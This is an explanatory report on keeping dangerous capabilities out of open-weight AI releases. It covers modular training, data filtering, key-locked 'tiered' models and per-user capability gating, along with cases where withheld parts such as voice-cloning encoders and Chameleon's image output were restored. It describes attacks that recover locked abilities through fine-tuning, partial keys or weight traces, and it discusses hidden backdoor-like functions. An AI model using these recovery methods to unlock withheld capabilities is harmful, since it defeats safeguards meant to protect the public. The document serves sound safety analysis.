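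Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against a small attack of half a million tokens, which they describe as modeling a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 150 million tokens of distinct text, roughly 300 times as much, in two passes, and the models still resisted substantially. Nobody has yet tried an attack that large on GRAM.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

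Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. They tested the version that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell, while the ratio on general text stayed close to the baseline's. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to filtering's at every size. The researchers suspect that small models gain mostly from general features of language that they can learn from any text, while large models gain more from specialist material.

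The trend is encouraging because a method that worked only on small models would be useless to a frontier developer. But the evidence is weaker for the largest models, with only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at each smaller size. GRAM's virology score was also unexpectedly high at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients, which they made without reducing the amount of virology text to compensate.

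Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but this partly reflects the test's design. The attack used the same half a million tokens at every size, which was about 1.3% of the training text on each removed subject at 800 million parameters and about 0.2% at 5 billion.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few included in a prompt.

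### When half the labels are missing

All these methods depend on labels that identify the dangerous text, and real labels contain mistakes. Shilov and colleagues note that a classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* study caught 98% of the hazardous biology text, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. A stricter threshold would flag less harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 400 million parameters by removing the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as general, so the supposedly clean model learned from half of the sensitive material. GRAM ran and adjusted the core and all four modules whenever a label was missing. With every module switched off, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general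 text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

An effect called absorption probably explains this. Once labelled virology papers have made one module good at virology, an unlabelled virology paper mostly changes that module too, so the knowledge collects in a part the developer can remove. Shilov and colleagues found evidence for this with an earlier method, selective gradient masking, which reserves a few of a model's existing parameters for the sensitive subject. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, and then deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish. The training data had included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model would after training on about 1 million.

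This is the best argument for GRAM over simpler alternatives, but missing labels are easier to handle than wrong ones. GRAM could treat unlabelled text differently because the researchers knew which text had no label. If a classifier confidently mislabels a virology paper as general text, GRAM will always use it to train the core. The researchers also removed labels regardless of how hard the text was to classify, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or ambiguous documents.

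The Wikipedia experiment is closer to real conditions, because Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic labels and some biology appears in articles about other subjects. Their method removed more biology knowledge than either filter for the same performance on other text, but required 5% to 6% more compute. Rathi and Radford propose handling poor labels differently, by filtering aggressively and training a larger model on what remains. That can remove nearly all the unwanted material, but it also removes ordinary text and weakens the model in general.

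### From research models to a public release

A developer would need more evidence before relying on GRAM for a public release. The largest model tested is less than a twentieth the size of gpt-oss-120b. It is also dense, meaning the whole core processes every token, whereas gpt-oss uses a mixture of experts. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that adding GRAM to a production system would take considerable work and introduce complexity that frontier developers may not want.

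They also measured success entirely by loss, which usually predicts how well a model performs on tasks but doesn't show what someone could do with a particular answer. Rathi and Radford's test of their filtered models is more informative because the models answered health questions from the public. The models could still produce medical words but almost always used them wrongly. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Nobody has published a comparable test of GRAM, or a trial in which people attempt a laboratory task with and without a module.

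Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation or erode it. The post-training data could contain the sensitive subject, in which case the developer would have to label that data too.

Filtering has worked reasonably well here on a small scale. Rathi and Radford's filtered models stayed near chance on medical exams after instruction training. When trained to refuse medical questions, a token-filtered model did so about twice as often as an unfiltered one, but a document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore withhold a capability and still train a useful safeguard for the same subject, though the filtering method matters.

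Results on gpt-oss, a large released model, are less reassuring. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite research that found one implementation of filtering ineffective. They think success may depend on details of the filter, but developers' model cards often don't say how much data they removed or how much compute they used to find it. So outsiders can't tell whether filtering fails on large models or whether this filter was poor.

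### Knowledge that separates and skill that doesn't

Useful and dangerous abilities are entangled when they depend on the same knowledge or skills, so that removing one damages the other. Roland and colleagues accept that if the overlap is large, there may be no method that separates them cleanly. Modules help a developer put a subject in one place, but they don't separate its harmful uses from its useful ones.

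O'Brien and colleagues suggest, as a rough distinction, that filtering works on precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. It works badly on general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without specialist knowledge. Some models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text became easier to manipulate in certain ways, perhaps because they had seen too little to recognise it.

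Virology can mostly be separated from other knowledge because it has its own vocabulary and literature, and the same is broadly true of nuclear physics. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering has had durable results for whole scientific fields and not for some narrower topics. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible may therefore have to remove much of virology, including what a vaccine researcher needs.

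The public model would also keep the general biology and reasoning needed to plan a virology experiment or work out why one failed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and their filtered models answered well when given the abstract of the relevant paper with each question. The researchers point out that someone who already has the right paper gets only limited extra help from a model that can read it. But a model that searches the literature itself could make up for a good deal of missing knowledge. Filtering should therefore be most useful for know-how that is hard to find or that nobody has written down clearly.

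The ability to find flaws in software is much harder to isolate. To spot a vulnerability, a model has to follow what a program does and notice where that departs from what the programmer intended, and fixing an ordinary bug requires the same ability. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as closely intertwined, and treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit one without limiting the other.

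Roland and colleagues' results don't answer that question, even though cybersecurity was one of their four subjects. Their cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, while the core trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting the papers, but the researchers didn't test whether any version could find a flaw in a program. A capable model could forget the papers and still find flaws. Their success with Lisp is little help on this question, because a programming language has a distinctive vocabulary and syntax, while vulnerabilities occur in every language.

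A developer could probably train some specialist hacking knowledge, such as details of particular industrial control systems or collections of known attack methods, into the removable part. Removing it would hinder an attacker who depends on the model for those facts. It would do much less to stop the model from finding new flaws by reading code. Removing that ability too would probably leave a public model that few programmers wanted.

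## Releasing all the weights with a capability locked behind a key

With GRAM and adapters, a developer keeps a capability private by never publishing the part that contains it. A developer could instead publish every weight but make one capability work only for people who hold a secret. An approved virologist would download the same file as everyone else and use the secret to unlock the model's virology capability.

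In an earlier form of this idea, researchers trained a model to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The lock was weak because the ability remained easy to recover without the password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a little further training often restored it.

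*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) instead proposes a key that is a list of swaps to make among the weights. Anyone can run the weights in their published order, and a key holder reorders some of them to get the private capability. The researchers call the result a tiered language model.

### A key made of swaps

Each swap exchanges the weights of two attention heads or two MLP units in different layers. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention block. The values of the weights stay the same, but they are used at a different stage of the calculation. In the main experiments, the key moves about 5% of the parameters. For a model with 180 million parameters, that means 2 swaps of attention heads and 878 swaps of MLP units.

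A toy model with three layers of one unit each shows the effect. The first unit adds 3, the second doubles and the third subtracts 1, so an input of 5 becomes 8, then 16, then 15. If the key swaps the first and third units, the key holder's copy subtracts 1, doubles and then adds 3, turning 5 into 4, then 8, then 11. Applying the key again restores the original order. The same is true of the real keys, according to the model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, one of the research models. A real model has many units in each layer, and the key leaves most of them in place.

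Someone without the key has to work out which units move and how they pair up. If a model has N units and the key contains k swaps, then

number of possible keys = N! ÷ ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!).

Six units and two swaps allow 45 possible keys. The 180-million-parameter model allows so many that specifying one takes about 48,000 bits, or 5.85 kibibytes (KiB).

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, an existing open-weight model, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Training had fitted each unit to its place, so moving the units damaged the model. The developer therefore has to train the model from the start to work with its units in either order.

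### Training for two orders at once

The first stage of training uses only public text. The model predicts each batch twice, once with its weights in the public order and once with them in the keyed order. Training updates the movable weights, the 5% that the key rearranges, using only the keyed prediction. It updates the other 95% using both predictions equally. The public model still uses the movable weights in its calculations, but training never adjusts them to improve its predictions, so the other 95% learn to make those predictions without depending on them.

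The private material comes in at the second stage. The researchers freeze the fixed weights and train the movable ones on it, always in the keyed order. Because the public model contains the same numbers, this could change its behaviour too, and the researchers add a penalty to prevent that:

total loss = loss on private data in the keyed order + β × drift of the public model.

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the public model's probabilities for the next token have moved from what they were before this stage. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes drift, and the researchers used 0.1. A larger β reduces drift, but the keyed model then learns less of the private material.

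### Spanish, instructions and 400 invented people

Models with 180 million and 650 million parameters are too small to have the dangerous abilities a developer would want to lock up, so the researchers used three harmless stand-ins.

They taught the larger model Spanish in the keyed order, using 4 billion tokens of text. The keyed model steadily improved at predicting Spanish without getting worse at English, while the public model did not improve at Spanish. Given the opening words "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the keyed model continued in coherent Spanish, while the public model repeated fragments of the prompt. An experiment with Portuguese gave similar results.

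For the second task, they trained the 650-million-parameter model to follow instructions and used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge the answers. The keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85% within 500 training steps, and the public model's fell to about 15%. Since the two rates started level and add up to about 100%, the judge was probably comparing the two versions with each other. If so, the public model's lower score may not mean its answers got worse.

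The third task was memorising facts. The researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the 180-million-parameter model on their biographies. They then gave it three statements about a person and had it complete the fourth. The keyed model learned to do this perfectly, and the public model never got one right.

One model can also have several keys. In a three-key version, the first key unlocked German, the second unlocked German and Turkish, and the third unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish. The public model's loss on English varied by less than 0.005 throughout.

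These results show that the separation works in normal use for very different kinds of learning. But gpt-oss-120b has about 180 times as many parameters as the larger of the two models, and the researchers warn that the public and keyed orders might interfere with each other differently in models that large.

### What the lock costs

Predicting every batch in both orders roughly doubles the computation in the first stage. The researchers found that they could run the keyed prediction once every 20 steps instead, which adds only about 5%. The public model was unaffected. The keyed model was slightly worse, but the difference nearly vanished after the private training on Spanish.

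The lock also slows the public model's learning, so that it needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If both overheads apply, a developer would spend about 11% more to get an equally good public model. That estimate comes from the 180-million-parameter models. For a frontier developer, 11% could be a large sum.

The key is far smaller than a LoRA adapter with similar performance. In the most compact encoding, the key would take 5.85 KiB for the smaller model and 12.71 KiB for the larger, compared with about 3 MiB and 11 MiB for the adapter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would take an estimated 266 KiB and the adapter 1.9 GiB.

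The saving is less useful than the ratio of several thousand to one suggests. Weights for a model of that size take up roughly 200 gigabytes, so an approved user who has already downloaded them can easily download another two gigabytes. A key that fits in an email is also easier to leak, and the developer can't revoke it for someone who already has the weights.

### Trying to get in without the key

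El Feghali and colleagues used the invented biographies to test the lock, because an exact match with a made-up salary is clear evidence of a leak.

They first considered an attacker who has half of the private data and trains on it to try to recover the rest. They took the public model, which had 400 biographies locked inside it, fine-tuned it on 200 of them and tested it on the other 200. For comparison, they did the same to an ordinary model and to a tiered model that had not yet had its private training. All three learned the first 200 at about the same rate, and none produced a single correct answer about the others, even after 100 passes through the data.

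To simulate another attacker, one who had obtained part of the key, the researchers applied random portions of it, making 100 attempts at each size. The locked capability stayed almost entirely hidden until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, after which the model's accuracy rose steeply.

The weights showed a trace of the key. After private training, many of the movable MLP units had unusually small weights. A simple test based on this, given the number of units to look for, scored about 0.54, where 1 would mean identifying exactly the right units. The test could not tell how the units paired up, so it did not open the lock, but the trace could narrow a better-equipped attacker's search.

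Three failed attacks are weak evidence of security. The researchers have no cryptographic proof, meaning a mathematical argument that breaking the lock would require solving a problem known or believed to be infeasible. A huge number of possible keys doesn't prove that a lock is secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because a partly correct guess produces recognisable words. The partial-key test is encouraging on this point, but it checked for only one kind of clue, which was whether the model correctly recited a hidden fact.

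Attempts to hide the weights of models that companies run on customers' devices give reason for caution about tiered models. Engineers have tried to disguise the weights by secretly reordering, rescaling or masking them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers typically declared their schemes secure after showing that a few obvious attacks failed, and it demonstrates a weakness that several prominent schemes share. Those schemes protect a model in different circumstances, so this doesn't show that tiered models are broken.

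### Secrets and skills

In the first of the three attacks, the researchers had invented each person separately, so knowing that one of them is a doctor who likes swimming doesn't help in guessing another's salary. An attacker could learn the second 200 biographies only by extracting them from the weights, and nobody managed it. But the public model learned the first 200 as readily as the ordinary model did. The lock hides what the keyed model has learned, but it doesn't stop the public model from learning the same things from another source.

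This matters little when the locked capability depends on data that outsiders can't get. If the capability came from a drug company's unpublished laboratory results, for example, an outsider without the key has nothing to train on. The same is true of a licensed database that the owner has kept off the internet.

Skills are different because a model can often learn them from public material. The researchers taught their keyed model to follow instructions with Alpaca, a published collection of instructions and answers. Anyone could train the public model on the same collection without the key, and could do the same with Spanish. El Feghali and colleagues didn't attack either ability, so it is also unknown whether a skill locked in the weights would come back faster than it could be learned afresh. Tests on memorised facts about unrelated people can't settle this, because training on a few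 examples of a skill may restore all of it.

Much of virology is in journals and textbooks, but some is in unpublished protocols and the experience of particular laboratories. A lock could protect the unpublished knowledge. For the published knowledge, the public model should resist relearning no better than a model trained on data with virology filtered out, because neither has learned from that material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have also withstood far more fine-tuning than the 200 short biographies used against the tiered model.

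A developer might also try to make the public model harder to train further. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, replaced each MLP in a model with a much deeper and narrower network that gives almost the same output. The new version runs about as fast as the original, but training it further takes far more memory. This hinders both an attacker who wants to teach the model virology and a hospital that wants to adapt it to its own records.

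Sakamoto and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a lock should hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. They also accept that no such lock can stop an attacker who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, or to train a new one to copy the locked model's outputs.

### Different restrictions for each user of a hosted model

A developer that hosts its model has an easier task, because it controls how the model runs. Most services give different groups of users different filters or separate models. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) instead adjusts one set of weights for each user. An anonymous user might get a setting that weakens the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, while a vetted vaccine researcher gets one that weakens only chemistry.

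The method extends a technique from Rauba, Seputis and colleagues' *No More, No Less* (2026). It divides blocks of weights into components and trains the model to keep working when the service drops some of them, always starting from the end of a fixed sequence. Vanagas and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 84 separate controls with ten levels each. That allows 10^84 settings, too many to test, so they searched a shortlist for settings that lowered scores on WMDP questions about one dangerous subject while preserving ordinary knowledge and fluency.

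Suppose a model has three such controls, and level 10 means full ability. A biology restriction sets them to 10, 4 and 10, and a chemistry restriction sets them to 6, 10 and 10. A user under both restrictions gets the lower level at each control, which is 6, 4 and 10. But if one user is under only the biology restriction and another is under only the chemistry restriction, each can ask questions for the other. Vanagas and colleagues therefore assess the pair at the higher level for each control, which is 10, 10 and 10, the same as the unrestricted model.

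Lowering a single control raised the model's score in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points, so adding a second restriction could in principle weaken the first. On questions that the search had not used, however, no combination of restrictions restored more than 2.4 points of what a single restriction had removed, and none of these reversals was statistically significant.

But restrictions that look harmless when tested separately can seriously reduce a model's usefulness when combined. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a history question 10 points above the best wrong answer, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, with a margin of 4, but under both the margin is −2 and it gets the question wrong. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single restriction changed the score on subjects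 such as philosophy and US history by more than 1.6 percentage points, but three together lowered it by 17.1.

Vanagas and colleagues split their questions in half before starting, searched for good settings on one half, and looked at the other half only once. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B in percentage points.

| Subject | Unrestricted model's lead over guessing, held-out questions | Fall in score, questions used in the search | Fall in score, held-out questions |
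|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40.1 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Chemistry | 22.8 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 16.6 | 3.4 | −1.0 (the score rose) |

The held-out figures are fairer because a search through many settings will pick some that did well on the search questions by luck. On the held-out questions, the biology restriction removed less than a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing, so a restricted user would still have access to most of its biology knowledge.

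The researchers found no cybersecurity setting that stayed within their limit of a 10% loss of fluency, measured by how well the model predicts ordinary text. This fits the view that hacking ability is hard to separate from general ability, although their own test found no unusually broad link between cybersecurity and other subjects, and they didn't measure the effect on ordinary programming. They had also predicted that combining restrictions would expose those that hid the model's answers without removing the knowledge. They reported a correlation of 0.88 on the search questions, but the prediction failed on the held-out questions, where the correlation was −0.39.

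All of these results assume that users see only the model's outputs. Anyone with the weights could leave every control at its highest level, and Vanagas and colleagues state that their restrictions don't survive changes to the weights. In a tiered model, by contrast, the version that works without a secret is the weaker one. Capability gating might eventually let an open-core developer host one model instead of several, but it offers no way to publish that model safely.

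### Whether a locked ability is open

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali and colleagues also object on principle to withholding adapter weights. They argue that it "goes against the spirit of open science" and prevents outsiders from doing research such as interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. They see publishing everything in a single file as a way to avoid this.

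The objection has some force, because outsiders have learned a lot from complete weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines' account of its own release policy, says researchers could discover that trained refusals are shallow only by studying the weights directly. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behavior. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models and for many interpretability questions, but that questions about the influence of training data often also require the data.

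But most of this research involves running the model. Without the key, a researcher can't make a tiered model use its virology knowledge, and so can't test how good that knowledge is, observe the internal states that produce an answer, or check the developer's claims about it. The researcher has all the weights but is hardly better off than if the developer had withheld a virology module. The public model is fully open to study in both cases, and the complete file mainly adds the chance to examine the lock.

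McGill-NLP published its TLM-70M together with the key, so anyone can run the locked and unlocked versions and compare them. This serves open science well, but only because the lock is a demonstration and doesn't protect anything.

Key holders gain more than other researchers. A laboratory with confidential patient data could run the unlocked model on its own computers, so the data would never go to an outside company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as one of the main benefits of open weights. It is an advantage over a hosted service, but not much of one over a module, because the developer could send the laboratory the module file instead.

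A locked ability can also make the public weights harder to trust, because outsiders have only the developer's word that the key unlocks virology and nothing else. The closest forerunner of tiered models, a 2020 method called TrojanNet, hid one neural network inside another by secretly rearranging the weights. The research reviewed in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) doesn't settle whether inspection would find such hidden functions. Some are easy to see in the weights even though no efficient test of the model's outputs could detect them. Others have gone undetected by particular methods of inspection, but there is no proof that every method would miss them.

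The most serious objection to the lock is that the developer can't recall the weights after releasing them. A leaked key or a successful attack would unlock every downloaded copy, including copies made years earlier, whereas the developer could still fix or delete a module kept on its own machines. A company might accept that risk for modestly sensitive unpublished data, in exchange for a single file that all its customers can use. But the present evidence, from three attacks on small models, doesn't justify the risk when the locked capability is help with dangerous viruses, and withholding the module is safer.

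## Whether withheld parts have stayed out of public hands

A developer that keeps a capability on its own machines needn't worry about a leaked key, but outsiders may get the capability in other ways. They can restore it by modifying the published part, rebuild it independently (for instance, from a scientific paper), or get a similar model from another supplier. The developer can make restoration harder by separating the capability more cleanly from the published part, and rebuilding harder by publishing less about its methods, but it can't control what other suppliers release.

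Developers have tried such splits with speech, image and biology models. In several cases, the missing ability was publicly available within months.

### Speech models without voice cloning

Three developers of text-to-speech models have made almost the same split. These models take two inputs, the words to speak and a numerical description of a voice. A component called an encoder produces the description from a short recording. If the developer publishes everything except the encoder, people can make the model say anything, but only in voices whose descriptions the developer has supplied. They need the encoder to copy someone else's voice, or "clone" it.

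Withholding the encoder is much easier than removing virology from a language model, because engineers designed the encoder as a separate component that the developer can leave out of the download.

Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, released the Kyutai TTS model in July 2025 with hundreds of ready-made voices but withheld voice cloning "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025). The complete system can imitate a person's voice, intonation and mannerisms from a ten-second sample. Kyutai says on the project page that it wants to ensure people consent to having their voices cloned, and it invites volunteers to donate recordings to the public collection.

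Kyutai had also considered a watermark, a hidden signal that marks a recording as synthetic. It rejected the idea, according to its model card *tts 1.6b en fr*, because anyone running an open model can easily switch the watermark off, and because simple processing removed the watermarks of existing text-to-speech systems in Kyutai's early experiments. Kyutai withheld a capability instead, since it didn't expect a safeguard to keep working once the model was public.

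Voice cloning reached the public anyway, through other Kyutai releases. Kyutai's *tts 0.75b en public* describes a smaller model that allows some voice cloning. Its speaker similarity score is about 74, close to the 77.1 Kyutai reported for the main model in its English comparison. In January 2026, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which has only 100 million parameters and runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* says users can clone a voice from any audio sample when they run this model locally.

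Kyutai did gate the new cloning weights. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* requires people to log in and review conditions that forbid cloning without explicit and lawful consent, while a version without cloning is available to everyone. But the gated weights carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone redistribute them with credit, so a third party could release them without having to restore anything. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* offers the English cloning weights so that its users can install the model without Kyutai's access check. It repeats the consent rule, but users don't have to log in or accept the rule before downloading.

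ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released MegaTTS3 on 22 March 2025, according to the project's entry on PyPI, a catalogue of Python software. It withheld the encoder "for security issues". Researchers could instead upload voice clips of up to 24 seconds to a queue, and the company would check them for safety problems and then publish the matching descriptions for use with the model. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc asked for the encoder and argued that withholding it kept outsiders from studying the system and finding its weaknesses.

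Another user, ACoderPassBy, supplied an unofficial encoder. Hugging Face's *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a public demonstration page, credits this encoder with restoring voice cloning. Visitors can upload a recording, type some text and hear it in the cloned voice. The page describes the result as "by no means the best voice cloning solution", although it works well for some purposes. By about July 2025, drbaph had combined the model and an encoder in *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, a 4.39-gigabyte collection. ByteDance's split therefore lasted about four months at most.

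Mistral, a French AI company, released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. The research paper, *Voxtral TTS* (2026), describes a model that can clone a voice from as little as three seconds of audio. In blind comparisons with ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial rival, native speakers preferred Voxtral 68.4% of the time for cloned voices and 58.3% of the time for each company's ready-made voices.

The public version comes with 20 preset voices, and Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs anyone who wants a different one to the company's platform. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from a project that makes software for running models, confirms that voice cloning fails with the public weights because they lack the encoder. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) says the audio component has 300 million parameters, split symmetrically between an encoder and a decoder. The missing encoder is therefore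 probably less than 4% of the roughly 4-billion-parameter system.

Mistral gave no reason in that announcement for withholding the encoder. It may have wanted to prevent impersonation, but it may also have had a commercial motive, since it earns money from the hosted version and the model's largest lead over ElevenLabs was in cloning. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* points out that the licence is also stricter. Earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use, while this one doesn't. Mistral attributes the stricter licence to the terms on the recordings behind the preset voices, but those terms don't explain why it withheld the encoder.

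An outsider has since found a way to work around the missing encoder. daily.dev's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* summarises an article whose author approximately cloned a voice from eight seconds of audio, in about an hour of computing on Apple M-series hardware, and published the code. Mistral's documentation, *Voxtral TTS*, has recommended a newer model since 31 October 2026, but that doesn't affect copies of the old weights or the workaround code.

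### Chameleon's missing image output

Meta trained its Chameleon model to understand and produce text and images in any order. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* reported that Meta released the model for research "with some limitations". The main one was that the public version accepted images but produced only text. Hugging Face's *Chameleon* describes the image generation module as not yet released. Meta's stated reason was that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but recognised that risks remained.

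About three weeks after the June 2024 release, researchers at the Generative AI Research Lab in Shanghai published Anole, a version of Chameleon that could produce images again. In *Anole*, a converted copy of the model, leloy credits an "innovative fine-tuning process". The researchers trained fewer than 40 million of the model's 7 billion parameters on fewer than 6,000 images, which took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors.

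Restoring image generation took so few resources because Meta had not removed the capability from Chameleon's weights. Meta had trained one set of weights on mixed text and images, and the download included those weights. By the test that distinguishes the two kinds of split, disabling image generation was closer to a safeguard than to withholding a capability.

The speech models are a less obvious case. Their encoders were absent from the downloads, so outsiders had to replace them. But the public part could already generate speech in any voice described to it, which is most of what cloning requires. A developer who asks only whether the missing file is secret may therefore overestimate the protection, which also depends on how much of the ability remains in the public files.

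### AlphaFold 3 and its independent versions

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind, including DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in the journal *Nature* in May 2024. They published a detailed account of the method but withheld the code and weights. Scientists could use a free hosted service for non-commercial work, initially limited to ten predictions a day, but it did not let them study how proteins bind to most potential drugs.

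The stated reasons were partly commercial. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. The developers had also consulted outside specialists about biological risks, but the restriction on drug molecules protected Isomorphic's business more obviously than it protected the public.

More than 1,000 people signed an open letter to *Nature* objecting that other scientists could not test or build on the results without the code, which the journal normally expects authors to provide. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, said he had asked for the code during the review and had not received it. Within days of publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but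 the company gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied.

By then, other groups had built their own versions. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. A team at MIT followed with Boltz-1 in November, just over six months after the original paper, and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Boltz-1 carried the permissive MIT licence, so drug companies could use a similar tool without asking for AlphaFold 3's weights, which Google DeepMind still restricted.

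None of these groups needed AlphaFold 3's weights. They had a thorough description of the method, a large public archive of protein structures for training, and the money and expertise to train a model. Most people lack that money and expertise, so independent rebuilding is much more demanding than what happened to Chameleon, but it can reproduce a withheld part even when the technical split is perfect. A developer can slow rebuilding by keeping the method secret, but this gives up the scientific scrutiny that the signatories wanted. If a capability depends on private data, rivals may not be able to rebuild it at all.

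### Biology models that never saw certain viruses

EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute both filtered training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of public biology models. These cases are closer to the virology example, because the developers left the material out of training instead of removing a component afterwards.

In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale, an American company, introduced ESM3, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. It published the weights of a version with 1.4 billion parameters. For safety reasons, it excluded viral proteins and material related to listed pathogens and toxins from that version's training data. The largest model, with 98 billion parameters, was available only through the company. Because the public version was much smaller and also trained on filtered data, it is hard to tell how much of any weakness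 comes from the filtering.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, in February 2025. The developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They reported that the finished model was poor at predicting the excluded viral sequences and the effects of mutations in the proteins of human viruses. They published the weights, the code and the filtered data. Evo 2 was not quite an open-core split, because they did not offer a fuller version to anyone, including approved virologists.

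By November 2025, Black, Hanke and colleagues had tested how well this exclusion resisted further training. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, they report fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 evade immunity, but scored only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another 2025 study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could rapidly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the original weights may already contain some of the relevant signals.

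These results are a reason for caution about filtering, but they don't show that Evo 2 can now design a dangerous virus. Predicting a sequence is much easier than producing one that works, and a score of 0.6 would be of little practical use. The results contrast with those for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models, which resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, counting both passes through the text. One possible explanation is that viruses follow many of the same biological rules as the organisms left in Evo 2's training data, so the model has less to learn. The tests also measured different things. Developers shouldn't assume that a filter that works in one kind of model will work in another.

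### Marginal risk and other suppliers

Even if nobody restores or rebuilds a withheld part, withholding achieves little when people can get the same ability elsewhere. Researchers therefore try to estimate the marginal risk of a release:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the part − expected harm if the developer withholds it.

Some harm is still expected when a developer withholds a part, because some people will use other tools. Suppose 1,000 people want to clone a voice for fraud and 950 could do it with existing models. Releasing another encoder would enable at most 50 more, although it might also make the other 950 people's clones more convincing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* recommends first estimating the existing risk and the strength of current defences, then looking for evidence of how much risk an open model would add.

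Voice cloning already posed a considerable risk when ByteDance decided to withhold the MegaTTS3 encoder. *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice-cloning models, describes unauthorised cloning as "inexpensive and scalable". It lists XTTS and Fish-Speech, both dated 2024, as open models that can clone voices, and both predate ByteDance's decision.

Kyutai's own comparison gives some idea of what its encoder would have added in July 2025. The table shows how closely each model's English speech resembles the original speaker's and how often it departs from the script.

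| Model | Speaker similarity (higher is better) | Word error rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS | 77.1 | 2.82% |
| CSM | 82.5 | 5.47% |
| Chatterbox | 70.3 | 5.47% |
| Dia | 69.7 | 4.16% |

CSM, from the American company Sesame, was already available to download. It matched the original voice more closely than Kyutai TTS did but made nearly twice as many errors. A fraudster with the complete Kyutai model would have gained reliability and speed, but could already imitate voices without it. Releasing Kyutai's encoder in July 2025 would therefore have added some risk, though far less than if no other model could clone voices.

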